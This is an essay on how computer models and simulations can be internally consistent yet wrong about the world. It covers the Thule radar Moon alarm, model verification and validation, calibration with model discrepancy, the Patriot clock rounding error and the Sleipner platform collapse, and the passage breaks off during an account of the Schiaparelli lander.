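# When computer models fail to match the physical world they are used to act in

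## How a model can be consistent and still wrong about the world

A formal model describes part of the world in explicit variables and rules, from which a person or a computer can work out consequences. A simulation runs such a model on a computer to produce the behaviour the model predicts. Structural engineers use formal models to decide how much steel a wall needs, and grid operators use them to find out whether the power will stay on if a line fails. Robots and some AI systems use a model of their surroundings to choose their actions, often without a person checking the prediction first.

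Programmers and mathematicians have good methods for finding errors inside a model, such as a rule that contradicts another rule, or a program that doesn't compute what its equations state. A model can pass all of these checks and still be wrong about the thing it describes, because they compare parts of the model with each other, or the program with the model, but don't compare the model with the actual wall or power line. Only observations of the world can reveal that kind of error, and they are less conclusive than one might hope.

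### The false alarm at Thule

In autumn 1960, the United States began operating the first station of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), at Thule in Greenland. Thomas Ray describes the equipment in *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official study for the Air Force's Air Defense Command. Four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, sent out two thin fans of radar energy at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. Computers processed the echoes and passed the results to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado.

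The processing relied on a model of what would cross the radar fans. Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (August 1960) explained that a missile would pass through the lower fan and, seconds later, the upper one. Its engines would have stopped by then, so the measured positions and velocities would determine the rest of its path, as well as its launch point, impact area and time of impact.

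On 5 October, days after the station reached its initial operational capability, the Moon rose through the radar fans and NORAD's display went to alarm level five, the highest. The official histories do not explain why the equipment registered the Moon as missiles, but the cause was probably the way radar measures distance, which is by timing an echo. An object 2,500 nautical miles away, the estimated limit of the Thule search radars, returns an echo in about three hundredths of a second. The Moon's echo takes more than two and a half seconds, and the transmitter sends many more pulses in that time. A receiver that matches every echo to a recent pulse will calculate a distance for the Moon that is short enough to be a missile's.

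Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) made this alarm famous among computer scientists. Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. In Smith's account, the United States did not launch a counter-attack because officers at an informal conference took into account that international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. He took the story from a 1972 book by Edmund Berkeley, which relied on newspaper reports from December 1960.

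The official histories are less dramatic. According to Ray, the system produced no predictions of impact, so the staff at NORAD treated the alarm as false. The report from the upper fan also came twenty minutes after the report from the lower one, whereas a missile would have passed between them in seconds. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon, also report that there were no impact predictions, but they place the echoes in only one fan. They add that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, treated the alarm as false too. Neither account of the alarm mentions Khrushchev, but the detail appeared as early as 1961, in an opinion piece in the Hungarian-American newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó. In that piece, Air Marshal Slemon, the Canadian in charge at NORAD that day, asks where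 Khrushchev is and hears that he is in New York. Later retellings differ more. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the signals indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and notes that some versions describe a calm check of the system and others a sense of panic.

The difference affects the lesson, because people recognized the alarm as false from knowledge outside the system in Smith's version, and from gaps in the system's own output in the official one. Both could be true, since officers who saw no impact points may well have asked about Khrushchev too. It seems doubtful that the Moon nearly started a war, since the station was still being tested and did not officially become operable, even in manual mode, until 31 December.

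The designers had made no provision for the Moon, and all the accounts are compatible with this. They had considered other causes of false alarms. Ray records that in 1957 the Air Force required them to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. They had also planned a tracking radar for Thule to reduce the rate of false alarms, but a cap on funds had delayed it until 1961. Radars strong enough to detect the Moon routinely were new. In an assessment of missile defence, DDR&E (1961), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, observed that engineers had thought any radar echo from the Moon remarkable a few years earlier, and that such echoes were now numerous and powerful. With the better radar, the model needed to cover more objects. After engineers blocked the Moon's echoes from reaching the computer, they found that false alarms also came from vehicles driving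 near the reflectors, signal generators used by maintenance crews, and later satellites and their fragments, which needed a separate modification in July 1961.

### Program, model and world

Smith told the story to ask whether a mathematical proof that the warning software was correct would have prevented the alarm. Over the previous decade, the Defense Department had put many millions of dollars into program verification, the branch of computer science that supplies such proofs. Researchers could verify programs of a few hundred lines, while the missile shield that the Reagan administration wanted would need at least ten million. Smith set this difference in scale aside and argued that even if someone had produced a proof, it would not have prevented the alarm.

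Designers first settle on a model of the task and then write the program in terms of that model. A system that gives drugs to patients needs some rule for how fast the body absorbs the drug, perhaps in proportion to the patient's weight, but it can leave out the patient's taste in music. Traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal are built on a model in which every vehicle contains plenty of iron, so cyclists get stuck at them. Smith calls every model "partial" in this sense. A model has to leave things out because a complete description would be too complicated to use.

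An action affects the whole of the thing acted on, as when a drug goes into the whole patient, including all the features that the designers ignored. A proof of correctness deals only with the relation between the program and the model, which is separate from the relation between the model and the world. The program sets out step by step how to do the job, and the specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. Designers write both in terms of the same model, and the proof shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. Smith wanted his colleagues to call this "relative consistency" and to drop the word "correctness" completely.

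In his example, a specification requires two numbers, A and B, whose product is a given number C. A programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and runs it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, even though the proof is correct. The programmer then adds the condition that neither number may be 1, but the next version might return −1 and −14.

The factoring program's problem differs slightly from the one at Thule. The programmer asked for the wrong thing, though the program describes arithmetic correctly. The Thule designers knew they wanted an alarm if missiles were coming and none otherwise, but their description of what might cross a radar fan was too simple. A proof would have started from that description and succeeded even though it left out the Moon. A proof about an AI system's behaviour likewise covers only the environment that somebody wrote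 down.

Smith extended the point to simulation. Nobody can try out a nuclear defence for real, so its builders will test it against simulated attacks. But a simulation also relies on a model, and if the system's designers did not think of the Moon, the test's designers probably didn't either. Smith concluded that simulation tests only the relation between program and model. This is too strong as a general claim, because a simulator built by a separate team, or one whose equations have been checked against flight records, contains information about the world that the system's designers may lack. It can therefore expose mistakes in their model, though not omissions that the simulator shares.

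Comparing a model with the physical world can reveal errors that consistency checks miss. An industrial robot reaching for a wheel on a conveyor belt can use cameras and force sensors to compare the wheel's real position with its position in the model. To learn from this comparison, the robot needs adequate sensors, a way to revise the model, and a setting in which it can recover from small mistakes. Nuclear warning systems don't operate in such a setting, and neither do many of the other systems for which people most want a guarantee in advance.

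Smith added that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. That was a roughly fair description of computer science in 1985. Since then, philosophers of science have worked out in some detail what evidence for a computer model can establish, and statisticians have found ways to include the mismatch between model and world in their equations.

### Verification, validation and calibration

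Engineers distinguish verification from validation when they check a model. Verification means checking that a program or calculation does what its model or specification says. For example, a programmer might run a groundwater code on a problem with a known exact solution and compare the answers. Validation means checking a model against observations of the world for a stated use. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits observed data. A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which tests have shown it to be accurate enough for its use.

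Not everyone uses "verification" and "validation" this way. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) collected definitions from nuclear waste disposal, where regulators rely on models to judge whether a site will stay safe for a very long time. The US Department of Energy had defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". The International Atomic Energy Agency asked for "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in a real system". Neither definition mentions a use or a range of conditions, so a model that met either one would be called valid without qualification. The three researchers held that no model of a natural system could earn that label. They held the same about verification, by which they meant showing that a model is true,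 which takes much more than checking its code.

Oreskes and colleagues also describe how modellers can mistake calibration for a test. Some hydrologists divide their data into two parts, tune the model on one, and check how well it reproduces the other. This is a fair test if the modeller accepts the result. In practice, they report, the model typically does badly on the second part and the modeller adjusts the parameters again, which turns the second part into calibration data too. They call the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy".

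### What a match with observations can establish

The argument that a model cannot be proven true starts from the difference between closed and open systems. A piece of mathematics is a closed system because its premises fix the conclusion and nothing from outside can interfere. Statements about the world are open to interference. Oreskes and colleagues imagine an author who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise a paper. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. She had meant what she said, but her statement did not allow for that event.

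A groundwater model is open, meaning that some of its inputs are not fully known. It needs a value of hydraulic conductivity, the ease with which water moves through rock, for every block of ground at the site. The blocks can be anything from metres to kilometres across, but geologists usually measure conductivity on a much smaller scale and in only some places. They have to infer the other values, because knowing them all exactly would require digging up the whole site.

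When a model's output disagrees with the observations, something in the model is wrong, though the modeller may not be able to tell whether it is the main idea or a supporting assumption. A model that agrees with the observations can also be wrong, and this is harder to notice, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel. For example, if the water levels at the edges of a site are fixed and the groundwater flow is steady, the height of the water table inside depends on the ratio between how much rain soaks in and how easily the rock conducts water. A modeller who sets both at twice their true values will reproduce every measured water level, but the model will have the water, and any waste dissolved in it, moving twice as fast as it really does.

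Concluding that a model is right because it fits the data is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Suppose an author stays home to work on her paper whenever it rains. Finding her at home does not prove that it is raining, because she may be there for another reason. Oreskes and colleagues allow that a match makes a model more probable, especially if the observations are many and varied. They call this confirmation, which they regard as a matter of degree that never amounts to proof.

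So far, this argument applies to all of empirical science, as they say. Because it counts equally against every model, it doesn't help much in choosing between models. I would put more weight on the track record they cite in a note.

Hydrologists have audited calibrated models years later by comparing their predictions with what happened. Leonard Konikow and co-workers found that models that matched past data well often predicted the future very poorly. In another review of five such audits, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Sometimes the modellers had misunderstood the system, and sometimes conditions changed in a way they had not anticipated. In several cases, the calibration data covered too short a period to include the natural range of conditions. The five audits show that a model can fit past data well and still be seriously wrong, but they don't give a general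 failure rate, because the sample is small and people may be more likely to audit models they already suspect.

### Adequacy for a purpose

Many modellers reply that a model doesn't need to be true. Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science who has written mainly about climate models, has developed this reply in the most detail. She argues that since scientists already know their models are false in some respects, they should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. For example, a flat street map misrepresents the shape of the Earth but is good enough for finding a house.

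The reply greatly weakens the argument from non-unique models. The groundwater model with both numbers doubled still has the correct water levels, so a builder can use it to find how deep the water table lies under a planned cellar, but a regulator can't rely on it to predict when waste will reach a village well.

Oreskes and colleagues had already answered a version of this position, which appeared in a 1991 report on the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The report required only that a model be adequate for a given purpose, in this case compliance with federal regulations. They replied that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. They also considered the suggestion that modellers validate a model for one process, site or range of conditions, and replied that different models could still fit the observations and that somebody would still have to decide how much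 error is acceptable. Finally, they disagreed with the report's view that tests outside the conditions relevant to compliance waste resources, because failures there help to show a model's limits.

Parker's position survives these objections, at least as a defence of validation in the modest sense. Who sets the tolerance is a real question, but it concerns the decision that the model serves, and engineers can state a use, a tolerance and a range of conditions and then run the test. The position cannot establish that a model that was accurate in the past will be accurate in the future. It also relies on somebody noticing when the use changes.

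Suppose a farmer sinks a large well next to the builder's cellar. The water table now depends on how easily the rock conducts water as well as on the old ratio, so the two errors no longer cancel and the model understates how far the level will drop. The model was adequate for the builder's purpose until someone acted on the ground it describes. Any system that uses a model to choose actions, including an AI system, has this problem. The observations behind the model may all predate the system's actions, but the system has to predict the conditions those actions would create.

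### When more data make a wrong answer more certain

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published a way of calibrating computer models that allows for the model being wrong. In its simplest form (they also included a scaling factor on the model output) it treats each observation as a sum:

observation = model output + discrepancy + noise

A measurement z can be written as z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε, where η is the model's output, x the conditions of the measurement, θ the model's parameters and ε random measurement error. The term δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the difference between the real process and the model's output at its best parameter values. Repeating the measurement under the same conditions averages out the random error but not the discrepancy, which is the same every time. Ordinary calibration omits this term, which is equivalent to setting the discrepancy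 to zero everywhere.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 how that assumption can cause problems, using an imaginary device called the simple machine, which turns effort into work. In the model, work equals effort times a constant efficiency, y = θx. The machine loses some work to friction, which the model omits.

The following example shows the effect, using estimates calculated directly rather than taken from the paper. The true efficiency is 0.65, and friction reduces the work done at effort x from 0.65x to 0.65x / (1 + x/20), so the proportion lost grows with effort. An experimenter sets the effort at eleven evenly spaced levels from 0.2 to 4 and measures the work with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.01. The least-squares estimate of the efficiency is the sum of effort times work, divided by the sum of effort squared. With more time, the experimenter repeats the measurements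 at the same levels. The table gives the expected estimate and the 95% interval around it.

| Number of readings | Estimated efficiency | 95% interval | True efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5626 | 0.5602 to 0.5650 | 0.65 |
| 110 | 0.5626 | 0.5618 to 0.5634 | 0.65 |
| 1,100 | 0.5626 | 0.5624 to 0.5628 | 0.65 |

The estimate is about 13 percent too low, and using a hundred times as much data makes the interval ten times narrower without correcting the estimate. The arithmetic is right, but the interval correctly describes the uncertainty about the slope only if the machine follows a straight line, which it does not.

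A careful experimenter would catch this error, because a plot of the readings would show an obvious curve. The readings at moderate efforts lie above the fitted line by up to six times the noise, and those at the highest effort lie below it by about eight times the noise. If the noise were ten times larger, the scatter in the eleven readings would hide the curve. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.54 to 0.59, which still excludes the true value.

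Adding the discrepancy term only partly solves the problem, because the readings fix only the sum of the model output and the discrepancy, and that sum can be divided in many ways. An efficiency of 0.65 with a loss that grows with effort reproduces the real machine exactly. So does an efficiency of 0.5626 with a discrepancy that is positive at medium efforts and negative at high ones. The phrase "best parameter values" is therefore ambiguous, since 0.5626 gives the best fit and 0.65 is the physical efficiency.

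Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that a flexible discrepancy term gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but they recovered the true parameter only when they also included realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy. For this machine, an engineer could specify that friction never adds work and takes none away when the effort is zero. Doing so requires some idea of what the model omits, which the designers at Thule did not have.

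Predictions beyond the range of the data are less accurate. At an effort of 10, the fitted line gives 5.63 units of work, but the real machine delivers 4.33. The experimenter has no readings in that range to reveal the error.

### Where mismatch enters

A mismatch between a model and the world can arise at several points, and a single failure often involves more than one, as when omitting friction leads to a wrong value for the efficiency.

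- **Something left out.** The model has no variable for a thing that affects the outcome, such as friction or the Moon.
- **A wrong parameter.** The equations have the right form but contain a wrong number. The number may come from a poor measurement, or from calibration that made it compensate for some other error.
- **Numerical approximation.** Computers keep a limited number of digits and often solve continuous equations on a grid of separate points, so a program's answer can differ from what the model's own equations imply. Verification can catch this without any observation of the world.
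- **Bad input.** The model is good enough, but a sensor or a person supplies it with a false account of the present situation.
- **Use outside the domain of validity.** The model is accurate under the conditions in which people tested it, and a person or an automated system applies it under others.

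## The Patriot battery and the Sleipner platform, 1991: errors from rounding and coarse grids

A computer counts time in ticks and divides a concrete wall into blocks, although both are continuous. Each approximation introduces a small error, which programmers try to keep far below the level that would matter. They failed in two well-documented cases in 1991, a Patriot air defence battery in Saudi Arabia and the concrete base of a Norwegian gas platform.

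Verification can catch numerical errors like these, but in both cases a mistaken belief about the world determined how much damage the error did.

### How the Patriot looked for a missile

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not fire at it. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates government programmes for Congress, attributed the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

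When the radar detected an object that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. It then processed only the part of the radar beam around that position, an area called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed that it was a Scud; otherwise, it treated the detection as false and dropped it.

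This procedure saves a lot of computing, but a wrong prediction also removes the evidence that would correct it. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports that the operators at Dhahran were expecting the Scud because another unit had tracked it as it passed overhead, but nothing appeared on their screens. A robot or AI agent that uses its own predictions to decide which sensor data to process can fail in the same way.

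### Why a tenth of a second has no exact binary form

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict a position, the computer needed the time in seconds, so it multiplied the count by 0.1.

Computers store numbers in binary, where the digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. A fraction has a finite binary form only if its denominator, in lowest terms, is a power of two. Ten is not a power of two, so the binary digits of one tenth repeat forever, as the decimal digits of one third do:

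0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100…

The computer's registers, the small stores in which it did arithmetic, were 24 bits long. In July 1992 the computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked backwards from the errors that GAO had published and concluded that the program kept 23 digits after the point and cut off the rest. The digits it lost are worth about 0.000000095, so the calculated time fell behind by that many seconds with every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times:

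3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The table gives the error for several running times. The third column shows the range gate shift that GAO published, and the last column shows the shift recalculated from the Scud speed in the text of GAO's report, 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,676 metres per second).

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
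|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 |

GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, which the report does not explain. Its table also misprints the calculated time after 100 hours as 355,999.6667 seconds, which would make the clock more than an hour slow. Subtracting the error of 0.3433 seconds from 360,000 gives 359,999.6567.

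Neither discrepancy affects the conclusion, because the relevant limit was a percentage. Officials at the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. Data from Israel had shown a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it reaches 50 percent after 20 hours and 250 percent after 100. Alpha Battery, the battery at Dhahran, had been running for over 100 hours.

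Rounding the last digit to the nearest value, instead of cutting off the remainder, would have reduced the error to a quarter of its size. *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023), which works through a textbook exercise on the incident, gives the rounded error as 0.086 seconds after 100 hours. At that rate, a Patriot battery would have lost track of Scuds after about 80 hours instead of 20, a limit Alpha Battery would still have exceeded.

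### A correction that reached only part of the program

Skeel noticed that the slow clock does not by itself explain the failure. To track a missile, the computer needs the interval between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. If both pulse times are too small by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all the error.

Suppose two pulses are one second apart and the first comes exactly 100 hours after switch-on. The table compares the ways of calculating the interval, treating the improved conversion as exact.

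| Method of conversion | First pulse (seconds) | Second pulse (seconds) | Interval (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact for both | 360,000.000000 | 360,001.000000 | 1.000000 |
| Shortened 0.1 for both | 359,999.656677 | 360,000.656676 | 0.999999 |
| Shortened 0.1 for the first only | 359,999.656677 | 360,001.000000 | 1.343323 |

If the program uses the shortened number in both places, the interval is wrong by a millionth of a second, and a Scud moves less than two millimetres in that time. But the whole accumulated error of 0.34 seconds enters the interval if the shortened number is used in only one place. The computer then overestimates how far the missile has travelled and puts the gate ahead of it.

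According to Skeel, programmers had written the original software about twenty years earlier in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. When the Army sent Patriots to the Gulf, programmers modified the software several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and at least one modification added a more accurate routine for converting time. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but Skeel reports that the programmers did not insert it in all of them.

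Skeel does not name his source for this, and GAO's report doesn't mention the routine, but the Israeli data support his account. If the errors had cancelled, eight hours of running would have shifted the gate by a few millimetres at most, not the 20 percent that was measured.

The original conversion gave the wrong time of day but nearly the right interval, which was adequate for tracking. The new routine was better in any test of it alone. The fault appeared only when one part of the program used the new routine and another used the old one, so finding it required testing the whole calculation.

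### What the Army knew before the attack

The Patriot's designers planned for a war in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected a battery to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the Army mostly put batteries in permanent positions to protect cities, ports and airfields, and the Scud missiles they faced flew at about five times the speed of sound.

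The batteries had no built-in data recorders. Portable recorders existed, but US commanders decided not to use them because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office received their data, which showed the shift after eight hours of running. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other users did not run their systems for that long.

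The project office nevertheless confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify how many hours. Officials told GAO that they had not expected anyone to run a battery long enough to lose targets, so they saw no need for more detail. They also had not used the Israeli data to work out when the system would fail, which required only multiplying eight hours by two and a half to get 20 hours.

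Switching a battery off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A crew that knew about the 20-hour limit could have kept the error harmless by restarting every few hours. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. Saǧlam adds that the cassettes had reached Riyadh on 24 February and did not have the highest delivery priority.

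Investigators had to reconstruct the failure because Alpha Battery had recorded no technical data. GAO checked the Army's account of the clock error against the machine instructions, so that account is solid. It is much less certain that an accurate clock would have saved the soldiers. Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds even when launched.

### The Sleipner A platform and the wall that failed

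In the summer of 1991 the company Norwegian Contractors was building a concrete base for Sleipner A, a gas platform ordered by Statoil, Norway's state oil company. The base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. To attach the deck, the builders had to flood the base until it was almost under water, float the deck over it, and then pump water out so that the base rose and lifted the deck. During this operation the base would sit about 20 metres deeper than in service, so the water pressure on its walls would be highest before the platform left the fjord.

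On 23 August the crew was lowering the base into the Gandsfjord, near Stavanger, when they heard a loud bang and water poured into one of the shafts. The pumps could not keep up. All 22 people on board got off. The base sank within 18 minutes, imploding on the way down. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million. Michael Collins and Frank Vecchio of the University of Toronto had investigated the failure for the Norwegian engineering firm responsible for the design.

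The leak started at one of the 32 tricells, the small triangular gaps where the straight inner walls of neighbouring cells met. The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with seawater once the tops of the cells went under. The water pushed outwards on the tricell walls with the full pressure of its depth, and there was no matching pressure on the shaft side. On earlier platforms of the same type, builders could control the water in the tricells through pipes. Ger Wackers, a researcher in technology and society who interviewed the engineers, found that Sleipner A had open holes instead because its designers judged the pipework unnecessary. His *Resonating Cultures* (2004) is the fullest account of how they arrived at the design.

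Water pressing on such a wall bends it and also tends to slide the middle of the wall out from between its supports. The internal force that resists this sliding is called shear. It is zero halfway along the wall and largest at the ends, where each support carries half the load.

This force can be estimated from the wall's span and the water depth. NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, published a simplified re-analysis in which the wall spans five metres between its supports. Collins and colleagues estimate that the wall failed under 65 metres of water. Seawater at that depth exerts about 650 kilonewtons on each square metre. A strip of wall one metre high and five metres long therefore carries about 3,270 kilonewtons, and each end has to resist about 1,600 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 165 tonnes.

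### Why the coarse mesh underestimated the shear

Sleipner's designers instead calculated the shear force with the finite element method, in which a program divides a structure into a mesh of blocks, or elements, that join at their corners. Within each block, the program assumes a simple pattern of movement, for example that a point midway between two corners moves by the average of their movements. It then finds corner movements for which the forces at the corners balance the load, and calculates the stress inside each block from those movements.

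The assumed pattern is usually too simple for the real structure, so the stresses inside the blocks do not exactly balance the load, even though the corner forces do. The difference shrinks as the blocks get smaller. Sleipner's designers had to represent a whole platform on the computers of the late 1980s, and their mesh had 23,000 elements, with only four in each tricell wall.

NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) shows how such a coarse mesh can give the wrong shear force. The shear force increases steadily from the middle of the wall to its end, but each of the simple elements in the demonstration gives only one shear value, at its centre. When a single rectangular element covers half the wall, that value is exactly half the shear at the end. An engineer who knows this can extrapolate linearly to the end of the wall and get the right answer. With distorted elements, even the value at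 the centre is wrong. On a mesh similar to Sleipner's, it was off by about 48 percent, and using it as the shear at the end of the wall would have given an error of about 62 percent.

The demonstration used flat elements with four corners, whereas Sleipner's were solid with eight, so it explains the kind of error involved but does not reproduce the original calculation. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that Statoil's own investigation found the calculated shear was 53 percent of the correct value. This is the source of the usual figure of a 47 percent underestimate. Other accounts put the underestimate at about 45 percent (NAFEMS's article) and 43 percent (Wackers's study).

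The designers had reasons for the mesh they used. According to Wackers, they made the walls thinner to save weight, then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. They fixed this by filling the sharp corners with concrete, which shortened the walls but also reduced the number of elements in each from six to four. Veritec, the firm that checked parts of the design, raised concerns about irregular elements. Two consultants reviewed them and had some in other parts of the structure corrected. Those in the tricell walls stayed because, according to a user's handbook, the program gave good results for skew angles up to 45 degrees, and these were skewed by 13 and 26.

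Wackers concludes that the design work contained no error, since nobody broke a rule and the mistakes became visible only after the platform sank. He explains persuasively why nobody stopped the design, but "no error" goes too far. By symmetry, the shear at the end of the wall is half the load, and the designers could have checked the program's figure against that at any time. This check was specific to the wall, whereas the handbook's rule was about elements in general.

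### From the shear force to the steel

Concrete is weak in shear, so engineers strengthen it with stirrups, steel links that run through the thickness of a wall. On Sleipner, a second program used the forces from the finite element analysis to determine where the concrete needed this steel. In the tricell walls, the stirrups stopped just below where the wall failed. Engineers at the design firm recalled a proposal to put a minimum amount of steel at every level, whatever the program calculated. It was rejected because steel added cost and weight, and because everyone trusted the results.

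The design underestimated the shear and also overestimated the wall's strength. Collins and colleagues found that the strength formula, from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, overestimated how much compression along a wall helps it resist shear. By that formula the wall would fail under 120 metres of water, almost twice the real figure. The wall had to withstand 70 metres, or 105 with the usual safety factor of 1.5, so it appeared more than strong enough.

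The formula misrepresented how concrete behaves, and a finer mesh would not have corrected it. Statoil's investigators also faulted the steel bars at the corners and concluded that the design would have been wrong even with correct forces, because the joint between the walls needed a separate analysis. Popular accounts that blame the whole loss on the mesh omit these other causes.

The two mistakes also kept engineers from checking the ends of the tricell walls by hand. The software checked several thousand locations under several hundred load combinations and listed the critical ones for engineers to review. It calculated too little force and too much strength at the ends of the walls, so it did not list them. People who review only the cases that an AI or other automated system marks as doubtful will miss any error that also keeps the system from marking the case.

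After the loss, Collins and Vecchio analysed the wall with a program that modelled how reinforced concrete cracks and deforms, using material rules drawn from years of laboratory tests. Their first run predicted that the wall would fail in shear under 62 metres of water, close to the estimated 65 metres at which it had failed. They knew that estimate beforehand, so the match is less impressive than a forecast, but the material rules came from separate experiments. Further runs indicated that the wall would have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued upwards or the corner bars in the parts without stirrups had been half a metre longer. Either change would have got the base through the deck operation, though without the intended safety margin.

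### Tests that would have exposed each error

The Patriot's error was zero at switch-on and grew with every tick of its clock, so the system could pass any number of short tests. To expose the error, testers would have had to run the whole tracking program for more than 20 hours, or start the clock at a large number and feed in two simulated radar pulses. They could have done either without a real Scud, but they would have needed to suspect that crews would leave the system on for days. The Army had assumed that crews would not, and it ran an endurance test only after the Dhahran attack.

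Sleipner's error was complete once the designers accepted the analysis, and running the same program again would have produced the same shear force. A second analysis with smaller elements would have produced a different value, a sign that the first mesh was too coarse, but not necessarily the right value. In NAFEMS's re-analysis, one common way of reading off the shear gave results that differed by about 20 percent between the two sides of the critical section, even on the finest mesh. The hand calculation gives the exact figure.

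Neither of these checks would have revealed the error in the strength formula, because finding it requires loading real concrete until it breaks. Norwegian Contractors did this after the accident. According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), a history of another Norwegian platform, the company commissioned full-scale trials of eight test sections, which confirmed the causes the engineers had identified.

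A crew could have reset the Patriot's error in about a minute, but Statoil had to replace the platform's whole base. Lost production was costing perhaps $1 million a day, and correcting the software would have taken too long. The engineers therefore designed the new base by hand, with the methods they had used for the first platforms of this type twenty years earlier. By the time new computer results were available, the design was finished and most of the structure was standing. The new base was successfully joined to its deck in April 1993.

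## Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R: landers that trusted a wrong altitude

The Patriot's computer ignored radar echoes from outside the area where it had predicted a missile would be. The software that lands a spacecraft without a pilot faces a similar choice when a sensor reading disagrees with the altitude it has calculated. It must use one, the other, or a mixture of the two. The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in 2016, and Hakuto-R, built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon in 2023, because their software handled such a disagreement badly. In both cases the altitude sensor was working and the calculated altitude was wrong.

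### How a lander calculates its altitude

A lander's computer maintains a state estimate, a running calculation of the craft's position, speed and orientation. Much of it comes from an inertial measurement unit, which contains gyroscopes and accelerometers. The gyroscopes measure how fast the craft is rotating, and the accelerometers measure every acceleration except the one due to gravity. The computer starts from a known orientation and adds up the rotation since then, so half a second at 10 degrees per second counts as 5 degrees. It adds up accelerations in the same way to get speed, and speeds to get position. This is called integration, and every error stays in the total. A gyroscope that reads 0.01 degrees per second too high will make the orientation wrong by 0.6 degrees after one minute and by 6 degrees after ten.

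To limit this drift, landers also carry a radar or laser that measures the distance to the ground. It measures along its beam, which slants if the craft is tilted, so the computer has to convert the distance:

altitude = measured distance × cos(tilt)

At a tilt of 20 degrees, a reading of 4,000 metres means an altitude of about 3,760 metres. The lander uses its gyroscopes to estimate the tilt, so an error in orientation also causes an error in the calculated altitude.

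The software then combines the reading with its own prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the sensor is more reliable than the prediction. The Kalman filter, the standard method, calculates K from the expected size of the errors in the sensor reading and the prediction. One absurd reading could ruin the estimate, so many filters discard any reading that differs from the prediction by more than a set limit.

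### Schiaparelli's upside-down calculation

Schiaparelli was a module meant to test landing on Mars before a larger mission planned for 2020. An inquiry chaired by ESA's Inspector General reconstructed its descent on 19 October 2016 from data the module transmitted on the way down. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) presents the findings.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and set the capsule swinging roughly two and a half times per second. The capsule briefly rotated faster than the gyroscopes could measure, and the measurement unit set a flag to signal this saturation. While the flag was set, the navigation software assumed that the capsule was turning steadily in one direction at the highest measurable rate, when it was swinging back and forth. The saturation lasted about one second, according to an early ESA statement quoted in The Planetary Society's *Schiaparelli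 investigation update; crash site in color from HiRISE*. By the end, the calculated orientation was off by about 165 degrees. The capsule soon hung almost straight under its parachute, but the software calculated that it was nearly upside down.

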